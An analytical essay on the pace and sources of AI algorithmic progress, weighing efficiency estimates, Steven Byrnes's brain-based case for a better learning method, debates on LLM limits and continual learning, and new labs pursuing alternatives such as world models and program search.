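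The best score on the index rose from 130 in June 2024 to 142.7 in December, when the full version of o1 came out. At the old pace, that gain would have taken about 19 months instead of six, so the index finished the year 13 months ahead of its trend. By June 2026, at 162.5, it was about two years ahead. This looks like a change of pace rather than a jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found similar changes in three of the four measures it tried, and for those three, a pair of straight lines was the best fit. But the old pace rests partly on scores from before 2023, which Epoch AI considers very uncertain. Also, a method that looks for a single turning point will tend to find one even if progress sped up gradually, as Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* acknowledges.

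### Where did the efficiency gains come from?

The index combines the effects of better methods and of more compute. Researchers separate the two by estimating how much less compute a newer method needs to match an older one. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that methods of training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.8 times a year. The next invention will probably bring a small gain if thousands of small improvements produced that progress, but it could bring a very large one if two or three inventions produced most of it.

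An older study suggests that algorithms usually improve in small steps. In 2013 Katja Grace examined several areas of computing, including chess, Go and physics simulations, and found that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes her conclusion that improvements "tend to be incremental, forming a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years". She also warned that her examples probably overstated the contribution of algorithms, since people notice and measure the problems on which progress is fast.

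Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started with a small modern transformer, swapped its components one at a time for older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Tested together, all the changes since the LSTM, including the transformer itself, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7. With generous allowances for things they had not tested, such as better data, the total was about 76, far below 22,000.

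Next they trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach a better one it needed 29 times as much. The gap widens because the two kinds of network improve at different rates. Suppose the avoidable part of a model's error falls as C^−α for the old method and as C^−β for the new one, where C is training compute and β is larger than α. Then the factor by which the new method saves compute is

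f(C) = k × C^(1 − α/β)

where k is a constant. The saving grows as people spend more. If α/β were 0.8, for example, a thousandfold increase in compute would make the new method's advantage about four times larger, without anyone inventing anything.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the compute of a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. At that scale, moving from LSTMs to transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. Another factor of 3.7 comes from a correction in 2022, when DeepMind researchers showed that developers should increase training data as fast as model size. Earlier advice had favoured larger models with less data. All the other improvements together contribute a factor of 2.6. The product of these three factors is roughly 3,360, which leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. Counted in doublings, the transformer accounts for 72% of the explained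 gain, and the transformer and the data correction together account for 88%.

The weak point is the length of the extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million adjustable numbers and InstructGPT had 175 billion, so a small error in α or β has a large effect on the result. The two big innovations still supplied most of the explained gain when the researchers varied the gap between α and β by 25% either way. But LSTMs may deserve a better score than they got, because people have spent years learning how to tune large transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for large LSTMs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the finding that progress has favoured large scales as conclusive, which seems too strong. Some evidence from practice does support the finding, however. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with less than a tenth of the chip-hours that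 Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model, and the innovations that helped most work best at scale, as Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* points out.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, builds on this study in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He thinks that, apart from the transformer, improvements to the core learning method have probably made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018. He checks this against nanochat, a small open project that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, some 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that the drop could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from fitting the software to the chips and 8 from better data. These four factors are guesses that he chose to multiply to 600, so they show only that his view is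 possible.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a much higher figure in 2025. He guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, through a stream of discoveries that mostly improve it by a factor of 1.2 or 2 and very occasionally by 10. Byrnes suspects double counting. If a company buys more chips, finds that they spend more time idle and then fixes the problem, it may record the fix as a better algorithm, although it has only returned to its earlier efficiency. But Byrnes says he has never trained an LLM, and Amodei can see improvements that his company does not publish, so outsiders can't settle the disagreement.

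Neither Byrnes's factor of ten nor Gundlach's total includes the two most recent major advances, human feedback and long reasoning. Byrnes leaves them out because he does not think they can be measured as efficiency. A reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* replied that they can, since a small model with such training matches a much larger one without it. One estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite makes the switch to reasoning models worth ten times as much training compute, though each answer then takes more computation to produce. The reader seems right, and including these advances makes progress look even more uneven, because they are large single steps.

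The estimates also differ because they use different baselines. A series of ever-larger transformers with one later improvement becomes 63% more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs, but its rate of progress is zero when measured against ordinary transformers. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its figure by measuring how quickly later models match a given level of ability with less compute. One commenter on that post objects that the result depends largely on a few models known for wasting compute, such as xAI's Grok 3.

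If Gundlach and colleagues are roughly right, we can infer little from the smooth curve about how inventions arrive. The transformer was a single large step, but it looked like steady progress because its advantage grew each year as companies bought more compute. The next such step might be equally hard to spot, because a method whose advantage grows with scale can look unimpressive, and might even do worse than existing methods, in the small experiments that most researchers can afford.

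### Breakthroughs that never came

A list of landmark methods leaves out AI's long history of failed ones. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, suggested that ten people could make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction in one summer. In 1958 the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, an early neural network, and said it expected later versions to walk, talk and be conscious. The same year, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person could do within twenty years.

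In the 1980s companies spent heavily on expert systems, and Japan's government began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers that would reason by logic and converse in ordinary language. Most of the companies gave up on expert systems within a decade, and the Japanese project ended without producing such computers.

The best-known attempt to study such forecasts systematically is *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala. They collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that the most common answer was 15 to 25 years from the time of writing. Simon's twenty years falls right in the middle. A forecast of strong AI by 2051 is also 25 years away, which is a reason to ask whether it rests on more than habit. (Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but Grace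 later traced this to a misread column in their spreadsheet, and they agreed.)

Their study can't be used to estimate how often promising methods fail, because they counted dates rather than methods. Nobody seems to have listed the breakthroughs that AI researchers announced and recorded what became of each. Probably most of them failed. Even among the improvements adopted widely enough for Gundlach and colleagues to test, most saved less than a third of the compute.

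A method that fails can still succeed later. A list of failed methods compiled in 1970 would have included neural networks, and one from 2005 might well have too. Experts have so often been wrong about which method would win because they had good evidence that neural networks did not work, and that evidence went out of date when chips and data improved. They have had less reason to be surprised by how quickly a method's full effects arrived. Anyone paying attention had ten years between AlexNet and ChatGPT to notice the method's progress, and neither brought strong AI.

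## Is there reason to think a much better method is waiting to be found?

AI's history shows that a neglected method can become dominant, but not that another such method exists. Steven Byrnes, who trained as a physicist and now works at the Astera Institute, thinks one does. He set out his argument, which is based on the brain, in June 2025.

### The argument from the brain

Byrnes points out that a group of humans can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without anyone stepping in to correct them. Over a longer period, humans invented language, farming and science without examples to copy. So human brains already use at least one way of learning that is powerful enough for strong AI.

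He then argues that this way of learning must be fairly simple. By his count, humans have about 25,000 genes, which also have to specify hair follicles and the rest of the body, so there is limited room for instructions about the brain. The genes also can't contain much that is specific to science or engineering, since human brains have hardly changed since our ancestors lived on the African savannah.

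Byrnes expects to find most of the answer in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It has around 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He thinks it is more or less a single learning system that starts out close to random and becomes good at vision, language or mathematics through experience. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers do, but the theories contradict one another, and their simulations are toys. If one of the theories were correct and complete, somebody could turn it into a program that did what a cortex does with help from a few neighbouring parts of the brain.

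He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, that LLMs lack it, and that somebody will find it sooner or later. He guesses this will take 5 to 25 years, though he says it could take longer.

Brains show that a much better method is possible, since they learn very differently from LLMs and need far less data. But we can know that something is possible and still have little idea when it will happen. People had always known from birds that flight was possible. If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* recounts that in 1903 the New York Times concluded a working flying machine might take one to ten million years, based on how long evolution had needed to produce birds. The Wright brothers flew about ten weeks later. Their aeroplane didn't flap its wings, and similarly, the first strong AI need not learn the way a brain does.

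### Does a small genome mean a simple method?

The human genome has about three billion letters. Each is one of four possible letters and so carries two bits, which makes the whole genome about 750 megabytes. The genetic instructions for building a brain have to fit inside that. But so do the instructions for the immune system, which biologists have found complicated, so a design that fits in the genome isn't necessarily simple.

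An LLM's recipe is short too. Nearly all of an LLM consists of numbers it learns in training, much as nearly all of what an adult knows comes from experience. The genome therefore gives no reason to think that the brain's method is simpler than the one AI companies already use. One of Byrnes's readers thought it odd to argue for something simpler than LLMs by pointing to brains, which are messier. Another suspected that parts of the brain's design are not in the genes and form only as the brain grows.

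Another objection is that, although the cortex is fairly uniform, AI researchers have little left to learn from it. A reader who had modelled the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, thought that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, building a huge predictive model of the world. LLMs would then lack a counterpart to the deeper structures, and strong AI might be an LLM with extra parts. The neuroscientist Beren Millidge has also said that machine learning has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets. If they are right, the leading laboratories would be well placed to add what is missing, and the result would probably continue the existing trend in AI progress.

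AI Impacts considered a more general version of Byrnes's idea, which it calls the "one algorithm" argument. If intelligence is simple, researchers might find it in a few steps, perhaps just one, and because it is so valuable, each step would bring enormous progress. AI Impacts was not persuaded, because people have invented plenty of simple things and large jumps are still rare. It would find the argument compelling on two conditions:

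- a strong reason emerges to think that intelligence is unusually simple, even by the standards of other inventions
- it turns out that very simple inventions do tend to cause jumps, and that earlier searches for jumps missed them.

Byrnes tries to meet the first condition with his argument about the brain, but the evidence from the genome only partly supports it, and he offers little support for the second. AI Impacts also mentions that deep learning may already be the one algorithm and need only more hardware and some adjustment.

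Humans' short evolutionary distance from chimpanzees is weaker evidence for a much better method than it seems. Evolution was not selecting apes for their ability to do physics, so the sudden appearance of physicists does not show that humans evolved a far better way of thinking. AI Impacts suggests that human success may owe more to groups than to individuals, because language lets people pass on what they discover. A person who grew up alone, even with an excellent cortex, would not get far towards building a rocket. LLMs, by contrast, are trained on a large share of everything people have written down.

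### Why hasn't anyone found it already?

One objection, which Byrnes associates with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, is that a much better way of building AI would be worth a fortune, so somebody would already have found it if it existed. Byrnes grants that very profitable technologies rarely appear unexpectedly, many years after people could first have built them. But he cites wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction as exceptions.

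The bats and suitcases don't help Byrnes much. Few people were trying hard to improve either of them, and no important measure of progress jumped when somebody did. The chain reaction is a better example, but Szilard could hardly have thought of it much earlier, because it depended on the newly discovered neutron. Byrnes accepts this and replies that AI researchers may now be in the same position as those physicists, who were missing a piece of knowledge and didn't realise what it would make possible. That is a fair reply, but it abandons the idea that researchers have overlooked a better method they could already have found, and nobody can estimate how long the missing knowledge will take to discover.

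He also compares the problem to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that remains unproved despite a million-dollar prize. Its proof might turn out to be short, since many proofs that took enormous work to find look elegant afterwards. Statisticians were similarly confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave them a fairly simple framework. These examples show that an idea can be hard to find without being complicated, but they don't show that this is true of the brain's method.

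Another of his readers gave a better explanation of why nobody has succeeded yet. A human brain may perform about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a lifetime. In 2025, that much computing cost roughly $200,000, and the reader expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. Until recently, hardly anyone outside a big company could have tested a brain-like method at the scale of a brain. Backpropagation, too, succeeded only after chips improved. The failures so far are therefore weaker evidence against finding such a method, but continued failure will be stronger evidence as these experiments become cheaper.

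Ryan Greenblatt, who also works on AI safety, has a subtler version of the objection. Before anyone has a complete version of a powerful new method, they will have a worse one. If that version is already useful, it will attract money and researchers, and the finished version will surprise nobody. Byrnes answers that a method which does not copy people has to learn from scratch, so its early versions would look weak next to LLMs, which easily pick up human skills from text. He compares this to inventing a better heat shield for rockets, which an airline would see no reason to pay for because it does not improve any aeroplane.

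The history of deep learning partly supports both Greenblatt and Byrnes. Banks found a use for an early version, as Greenblatt would expect, but most researchers kept ignoring neural networks. However, Byrnes's reply applies equally well to bad ideas. An obscure method with unimpressive results may be an early stage of strong AI, but it is much more likely that the method doesn't work.

### Do LLMs have a ceiling?

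Byrnes is confident that LLMs can't reach strong AI. He thinks they get most of their ability by imitating human text, since an LLM learns to predict text and then outputs what it predicts. A child, by contrast, will usually say "huh?" to a sentence she doesn't understand rather than repeat it. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to copy invented one, and Byrnes doubts that an LLM could do the same without having seen any grammatical text. Copying quickly gets LLMs to the level of what people have already written, but he doesn't see how it could take them much further.

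However, AI companies now use trial and error as well as copying, as OpenAI did to produce o1. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by trial and error, with no human games to imitate, and became far better than any human at both.

Byrnes's answer concerns quantity. In the imitation stage, every word of text tells the model exactly what it should have predicted. A long attempt at a problem tells it little more than "right" or "wrong". He cites a finding that when a model gets an answer on its first try after such training, the original model could usually have found the same answer within a thousand tries. Since a thousand is about 2¹⁰, the training has contributed roughly ten bits of guidance on that problem. Getting from a random network to a correct answer takes hundreds or thousands of bits, and imitation supplied those. (He warns that published experiments may lag behind what companies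 do privately.)

Ten bits doesn't have to be the limit. Once a model reliably solves problems that it used to get right one time in a thousand, it can start on problems that had been a thousand times harder for it, and then repeat the process. AlphaZero improved this way. A more serious limit is that a person or program has to mark the answers. A computer can check whether code runs or a proof is valid, but there is no automatic test for whether a new concept will be useful. Byrnes raised this problem in the discussion of his March 2026 post, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, when a reader mentioned a new system that seemed to make mathematical progress much as people do. The system relied on Lean, a program that verifies proofs, and Byrnes pointed out that humans had invented mathematics without such help. He left the question open, saying that time would tell.

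Researchers have built several alternatives to the transformer, such as Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM, that match it without clearly beating it. One critic takes this as a sign that all these designs face the same limit and that most progress comes from scale. Another reader replied that the limit may come from what the designs have in common. The reply seems right, because the designs differ in how they carry information from one part of a text to the next, but developers train all of them to predict text. A tie between them is therefore weak evidence about a method that learns in some other way.

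In July 2026 Byrnes added a related point to his original argument, referring readers to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He believes that researchers working within one approach quickly get close to the best efficiency it allows, so very large gains would come mainly from changing the approach. Gundlach and colleagues found that most improvements brought only small savings, which gives this some support. But rivals would also be nearly tied, and big improvements rare, if there were no better approach to find. Byrnes does not treat the history of LLMs as strong evidence.

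### Learning something nobody has written down

The most detailed dispute is about continual learning. An LLM's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, stay fixed afterward, so anything it learns while working has to go into its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* notes that when it was written, no leading model learned by changing its weights during use. Dwarkesh Patel, an AI podcast host, called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in 2025, and Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, agreed. Dario Amodei was more hopeful, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

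Byrnes illustrates the problem with an experiment that nobody had run when he described it. An LLM would be trained on text with all linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) removed, along with everything that depends on it, and then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. The test is whether it could answer difficult questions that the books don't cover and develop the subject further. Byrnes strongly predicts that it could not.

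Byrnes's reason is that a transformer processes each word through a fixed stack of layers. The fifth layer can use what the fourth computed about earlier words, but nothing from the sixth. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. If a chain of ideas like this has more links than the model has layers, the model can't follow it in a single pass. A student can learn the material because weeks of study change her brain. Byrnes says a model can't do the same by writing notes, because it would read them with the same unchanged weights and understand them no better than the textbook.

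A critic in the same discussion thinks that notes can help. Each word the model writes comes out of its last layer and goes back into its first, so with *L* layers and *T* words, the model can carry out a chain of up to *L* × *T* steps. However, the choice of a single word must convey everything that passes from one word to the next. A model might learn to write explanations that suit its own way of reading, and companies could reward it for doing so. Byrnes replied that no text could explain eigenvectors to such a model in one pass.

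His claim about the single pass is well supported, but his conclusion also requires that no sequence of notes, however long or well written, could break the subject into pieces small enough for the model to use. He has an intuition that this is true, but no proof. A company could settle the question by filtering a training set and running the experiment.

The critic also doubted that automating AI research requires learning on this scale. Researchers already have well-developed ideas about statistics, algorithms and neural networks, and LLMs have been trained on text about all of them. If many improvements need only those ideas, LLMs could greatly speed up research without inventing anything as deep as linear algebra.

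Companies are meanwhile looking for ways around fixed weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) observes that the field mostly treats continual learning as managing context, which often means having a model write notes to files it can read later. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that such notes will become quite useful during 2026 and 2027, though models vary in how sensibly they use them. When given an irrelevant note about an apple, Claude ignored it, while Kimi K2.5 always mentioned it.

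Other approaches do change the weights. In February 2026, the company Sakana AI published a method in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small update for the LLM. Byrnes does not count this as real continual learning. Companies could also let a million copies of one model each work for a week, then train its successor on what they had learned. Byrnes expects this to go wrong in the long run because training would preserve the copies' mistakes, and the successors would build on them with misplaced confidence. A reader replied that the copies could do experiments and have people review the results before anyone used them for training. That would catch some errors, but the process would again depend on humans.

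### Has Byrnes changed his mind?

In an interview in February 2026, Byrnes still held his main view, that LLMs would never match the human brain in some respects. But he no longer said that they would "plateau", because they could keep improving without becoming strong AI, as chess programs do. He also admitted that, if forced to guess in advance, he would probably have underestimated what coding agents can do. His interviewer, a lifelong programmer, had more or less stopped reading his own code because it was quicker to give an AI instructions. Byrnes attributed much of the agents' ability to the huge amount of code online and the billions of dollars that companies spend on specialised training data.

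His list of things that LLMs can't do has become more specific. He guessed that he could beat Claude Code at using a complicated programming language he had spent a year inventing and never put online. He expected that an LLM without further trial-and-error training would be bad at steering an oddly shaped robot with a joystick, even after a month's practice. He did not believe that millions of LLMs sealed in a data centre for a century could develop whole new fields of knowledge. Nobody has reported an AI that founded a billion-dollar company on its own. In March he added that LLMs had not come up with useful new concepts in mathematics, though this may not be true of the models of late 2026.

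Byrnes predicted that LLMs would remain ordinary research aids, like search engines and programming tools. The acceleration that METR has since found at Anthropic is larger than this comparison suggests, but it doesn't refute him, because a tool can make researchers much faster without being a researcher. If Lifland and colleagues are right that an LLM-based system will surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, Byrnes's view of LLMs will be very hard to defend. Naam's finding that AI handles much shorter stretches of real work at other companies fits Byrnes's view better. So does Patel's argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) that firms outside software are getting little from LLMs because the models lack important abilities, not because new technology always spreads slowly.

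Byrnes's claim may fit anything LLMs do. Superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AIs did so that July. Byrnes explains that people have published tens of thousands of Olympiad problems, which need only a limited number of techniques, so even a new problem resembles old ones. He may be right, but someone could explain almost any success this way afterwards. The linear algebra experiment and the private programming language are more useful, because he has said beforehand what he expects.

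Even if LLMs fail in the way Byrnes predicts, the brain's method could still be a long way off. One reader pointed out that the success of LLMs is the main reason people expect strong AI soon. If LLMs fizzled out, the reader would see no compelling reason to expect something much better within five or ten years. Byrnes also doubts that it would arrive in under five. If LLMs stalled, more people and money would go into alternatives, but the stall itself would not reveal how the cortex works.

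## Who is looking for a new method, and what have they shown?

Byrnes looks to neuroscience for the missing method, but most of the people trying to replace LLMs come from AI, and some have a great deal of money. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, lists "neolabs", new companies that aim to build superintelligence, many of them started by veterans of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

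Some neolabs are less radical than they sound. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe today's method as training a large transformer on human text, refining it, and then freezing its weights. They see fairly broad agreement that this alone will not reach AGI. Large research communities are already using the biggest models to work on some of the missing pieces, such as continual learning and much longer memory. Genewein and colleagues call these "evolutions" of the current paradigm. They reserve "paradigm shift" for completely new architectures or training procedures, which they consider nearly impossible to predict. Strong AI that came from an evolution would normally fit existing trends, so paradigm shifts matter more to the question of an unexpected breakthrough.

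### Models that keep learning

If engineers train a finished LLM on Portuguese law, they change some of the same weights that hold its chemistry, and its chemistry gets worse. Researchers have known about this "catastrophic forgetting" since the late 1980s. They often measure it by backward transfer (BWT), which is an average over all the earlier tasks:

BWT = average of (score after all training − score just after learning that task)

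A model that scored 80% in chemistry before the law course and 65% in chemistry after it has a backward transfer (BWT) of −15 points. A BWT of zero means no forgetting. Mixing old material into the new training helps, but someone has to keep that material and pay to train on it again. *TFGN* (2026) proposes a design that would make this unnecessary, and describes the problem as previously unsolved for a model with about nine billion weights. It also acknowledges that context windows of two to ten million tokens (pieces of words) already meet part of the need.

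According to DonanımHaber's *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi*, Google researchers have proposed letting models "sleep". While awake, a model would keep new information in short-term memory. It would periodically stop taking requests and copy that memory into new modules. The old weights would not change, which should protect what the model had already learned. The model would also "dream" by practising on examples it had generated.

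A group at Georgia Tech has tested a simpler approach, Inc. Russia reports. The researchers invented 41 scenarios set between 2030 and 2035, including one in which Brazil wins the 2034 World Cup, so that no model could have seen the answers. Their method, Synapse, has one LLM write news articles and questions about these events, then trains another on them. With Synapse, Google's Gemma 3 answered 79% of questions correctly, compared with 54% with a rival method. Meta's Llama 3.1 answered 74% correctly with Synapse and 63% with the rival. The updated models were sometimes worse at exact numbers, such as the wind speed of an invented hurricane, for which an ordinary database search worked better. Memorising the winner of a football tournament is also much easier than Byrnes's linear algebra test.

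Businesses already pay for a modest form of continual learning. Trajectory, a company with 18 employees, collects feedback on how a customer's model performs at work and uses it to retrain the model automatically. It has raised $45 million from investors including Nvidia, according to Inc. Russia.

The best-known models may also stay frozen for a commercial reason. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning after release is the loss of certification. A released model's test results, security reviews and official approvals all refer to one exact file, and once the weights change, nobody can be sure they still apply. The paper proposes a way for a model to learn without altering the released file, though one of the eight steps in its argument remains open. If certification is the obstacle, a laboratory could have continual learning working internally long before customers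 saw any sign of it.

*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) cites work ranging from replaying old examples on a schedule inspired by human forgetting to editing knowledge directly in the weights. So many people are working on continual learning, including at Google, that few specialists would be surprised if someone succeeded.

### Learning from experience

Reinforcement learning means learning by trial and error with rewards, as AlphaZero and o1 did. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of LLM training, which often consist of reinforcement learning, have begun to use more compute than the initial training on text. David Silver wants to train AI without any human text.

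Silver was central to AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, and now runs Ineffable Intelligence in London. In April 2026 the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round in European history. Its idea goes back to an essay on the "Era of Experience" that Silver wrote with Richard Sutton in 2025. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* summarises the idea as agents that would learn from the consequences of their own actions and keep adapting for months or years, as animals do.

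The best evidence for this approach comes from games. Three of Ineffable's new cofounders worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which in 2019 could beat top players of the video game StarCraft II. But a game has a score, and a computer can play millions of rounds. An agent learning to run a company might wait years to find out whether one decision was good. FrenchWeb's *Reinforcement learning vs LLM, INEFFABLE INTELLIGENCE lève 937 millions d'euros* lists three unsolved problems:

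- building environments rich enough to learn from
- paying for all the exploration
- keeping the learning stable at large scale.

Ineffable does not seem to have published results that address any of the three. Its news so far has been about money, chips and staff.

Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, started a company called Oak Lab in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. He calls current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and wants fundamentally new ideas, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. In an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and Javed explain their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complicated than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it will always be approximate and need correcting.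 They therefore think that training on synthetic data is "a big mistake", and if they are right, raising an agent inside a simulation would also face a serious problem.

Sutton also says that forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that regularly resets a few of a network's least useful units to random values. His group developed it because networks that train for a very long time gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. Resetting the units helps with that problem, but it doesn't obviously protect what the network has already learned, so his claim needs more support than the algorithm alone provides.

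Nichols (2026) reports in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* that Oak Lab's long-term goal is an agent that runs on 20 watts. That is roughly what a human brain uses, and far less than a single data-centre chip. The company is only months old, so its lack of a result is weak evidence about whether its approach will work.

### World models

A world model predicts the results of an agent's actions. With a good one, a robot can compare the predicted results of many plans before acting, then carry out the best one. Yann LeCun, who built neural networks that read cheques in the 1990s, left Meta in November 2025 to work on world models at his own company, AMI Labs.

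The obvious way to train such a model is to show it a video and have it predict the next frame. But most of a frame is unpredictable detail, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree. LeCun's design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), avoids this by predicting a summary of the next frame instead of the frame itself. One network, the encoder *E*, turns each frame into a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor *P*, takes the list for the present frame *x* and an action *a*, and estimates the list for the next frame *y*. Training reduces the error

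‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

The encoder can then ignore the leaves and keep the position of the car. But an encoder that gave every frame the same list would have zero error and learn nothing, so researchers have to add something that prevents this. Leiphone's *AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* reports that Pascale Fung of AMI told a conference in July 2026 that JEPA has a structural advantage over world models that generate the whole picture.

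The most impressive public result comes from LeCun's time at Meta. In June 2025 the company published V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan the movements of robot arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data, and get them to pick up objects and put them down. That took very little robot data, but moving objects is a long way from most intellectual work.

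AMI has raised $1.03 billion. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* that the company is starting with fundamental research and will not have a product in three months. AMI has given no date for its first world model, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) cites a September TechCrunch report that AMI and similar companies keep their work secret, so outsiders may not hear much before the model is ready.

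LeCun accepts that LLMs will become more useful for writing code, but in July he called them a dead end for human-level intelligence, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. But world models are not clearly an alternative to LLMs, since Genewein and colleagues mention explicit world models as a possible paradigm shift and also discuss better internal world models as part of the current paradigm's evolution. The label "world model" may not help much in telling a shift from an evolution, as LeBrun himself predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world model company to raise money.

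### Searching for programs

An LLM stores what it has learned in billions of numbers that nobody can read, whereas program search looks for a short piece of ordinary code. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019, co-founded the company Ndea to combine program search with neural networks. Each of his original puzzles shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid.

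The search needs a way to compare candidate programs, and a common one is to add two lengths:

total = length of the program + length of the corrections it still needs

The program with the smallest total is chosen. A program that listed the example answers would need no corrections, but it would be long, so the score favours programs that express the rule. But with 100 basic operations, there are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible ten-step programs, far too many to try. Genewein and colleagues point out that adding compute alone to the search fails on almost every realistic problem, and that progress comes from better ways of choosing where to look.

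In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested how far program search could go without a neural network. Their system, AlexNot, evolves a population of programs, guided by simple pattern-matching rules. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in the harder ARC-AGI-2 set, at $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger compare this with the top three scores of 2025, from systems that cost over 5,000 times as much. The comparison probably favors AlexNot, because those systems were tested on hidden puzzles, while developers can study the public ones. When they combined AlexNot with the previous year's best neural system, the pair scored 31.53% in the official contest. Case and Danger present AlexNot as evidence that adding more readable code to neural networks would help, and do not want the field to give those networks up.

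### Copying the brain

The company Pathway has built BDH-CQ, a model inspired by the way connections between neurons strengthen with use. It has 150 million adjustable numbers, hundreds of times fewer than many well-known LLMs. It solved almost 30% of the original ARC-AGI puzzles, according to Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*. OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly better on its lowest setting and cost about 11 times as much. But Luna is a general-purpose model, so part of its price presumably pays for abilities that the puzzles don't test, and many models score far higher than either. Pathway's researchers think a bigger version of their design would do much better, but they would have to build one to find out.

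Brain emulation would copy a brain more literally. Researchers would scan every neuron and connection, then simulate them on a computer, perhaps without understanding how the brain thinks. In 2024 a large collaboration published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has some 86 billion, about 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what a simulation needs, such as how each connection changes as the animal learns. Emulation is very different from the methods the leading laboratories are pursuing, but people would see it coming for years because scanning a human brain would take an enormous project.

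### Who would be surprised?

These programmes differ more in how closely the big companies follow them than in how much they have proved.

| Programme | Who follows it | Left-field if it brought strong AI decades early? |
|---|---|---|
| Continual learning added to LLMs | Google and most of the field | No |
| Learning without human text | Google and Nvidia, as investors in Ineffable | Yes, but a few companies might know early |
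| World models | Nvidia, Samsung and others, as investors in AMI | Only if the design replaced LLMs |
| Program search | Researchers who compete on ARC-AGI | Yes |
| Brain-inspired networks | Small companies such as Pathway | Yes |
| Brain emulation | Neuroscientists | Yes, but with years of warning |

Ineffable shows that a company can be outside the main bet without being hidden. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Google and Nvidia have invested in the company, and that it trains its systems on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. Google may not know what Silver's team has found, but it knows roughly how much computing the team uses. If the team suddenly ordered ten times as much, that would be a fairly good sign that it had found something important.

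The money isn't strong evidence that these methods will work. If investors believe that a successful Ineffable would be worth $1 trillion, a 0.5% chance of success is enough to justify a valuation of $5 billion, ignoring the years they would have to wait. Investors paid mostly for the founders' reputations. They invested without an early version of the method that was already useful, contrary to what Greenblatt's argument would suggest.

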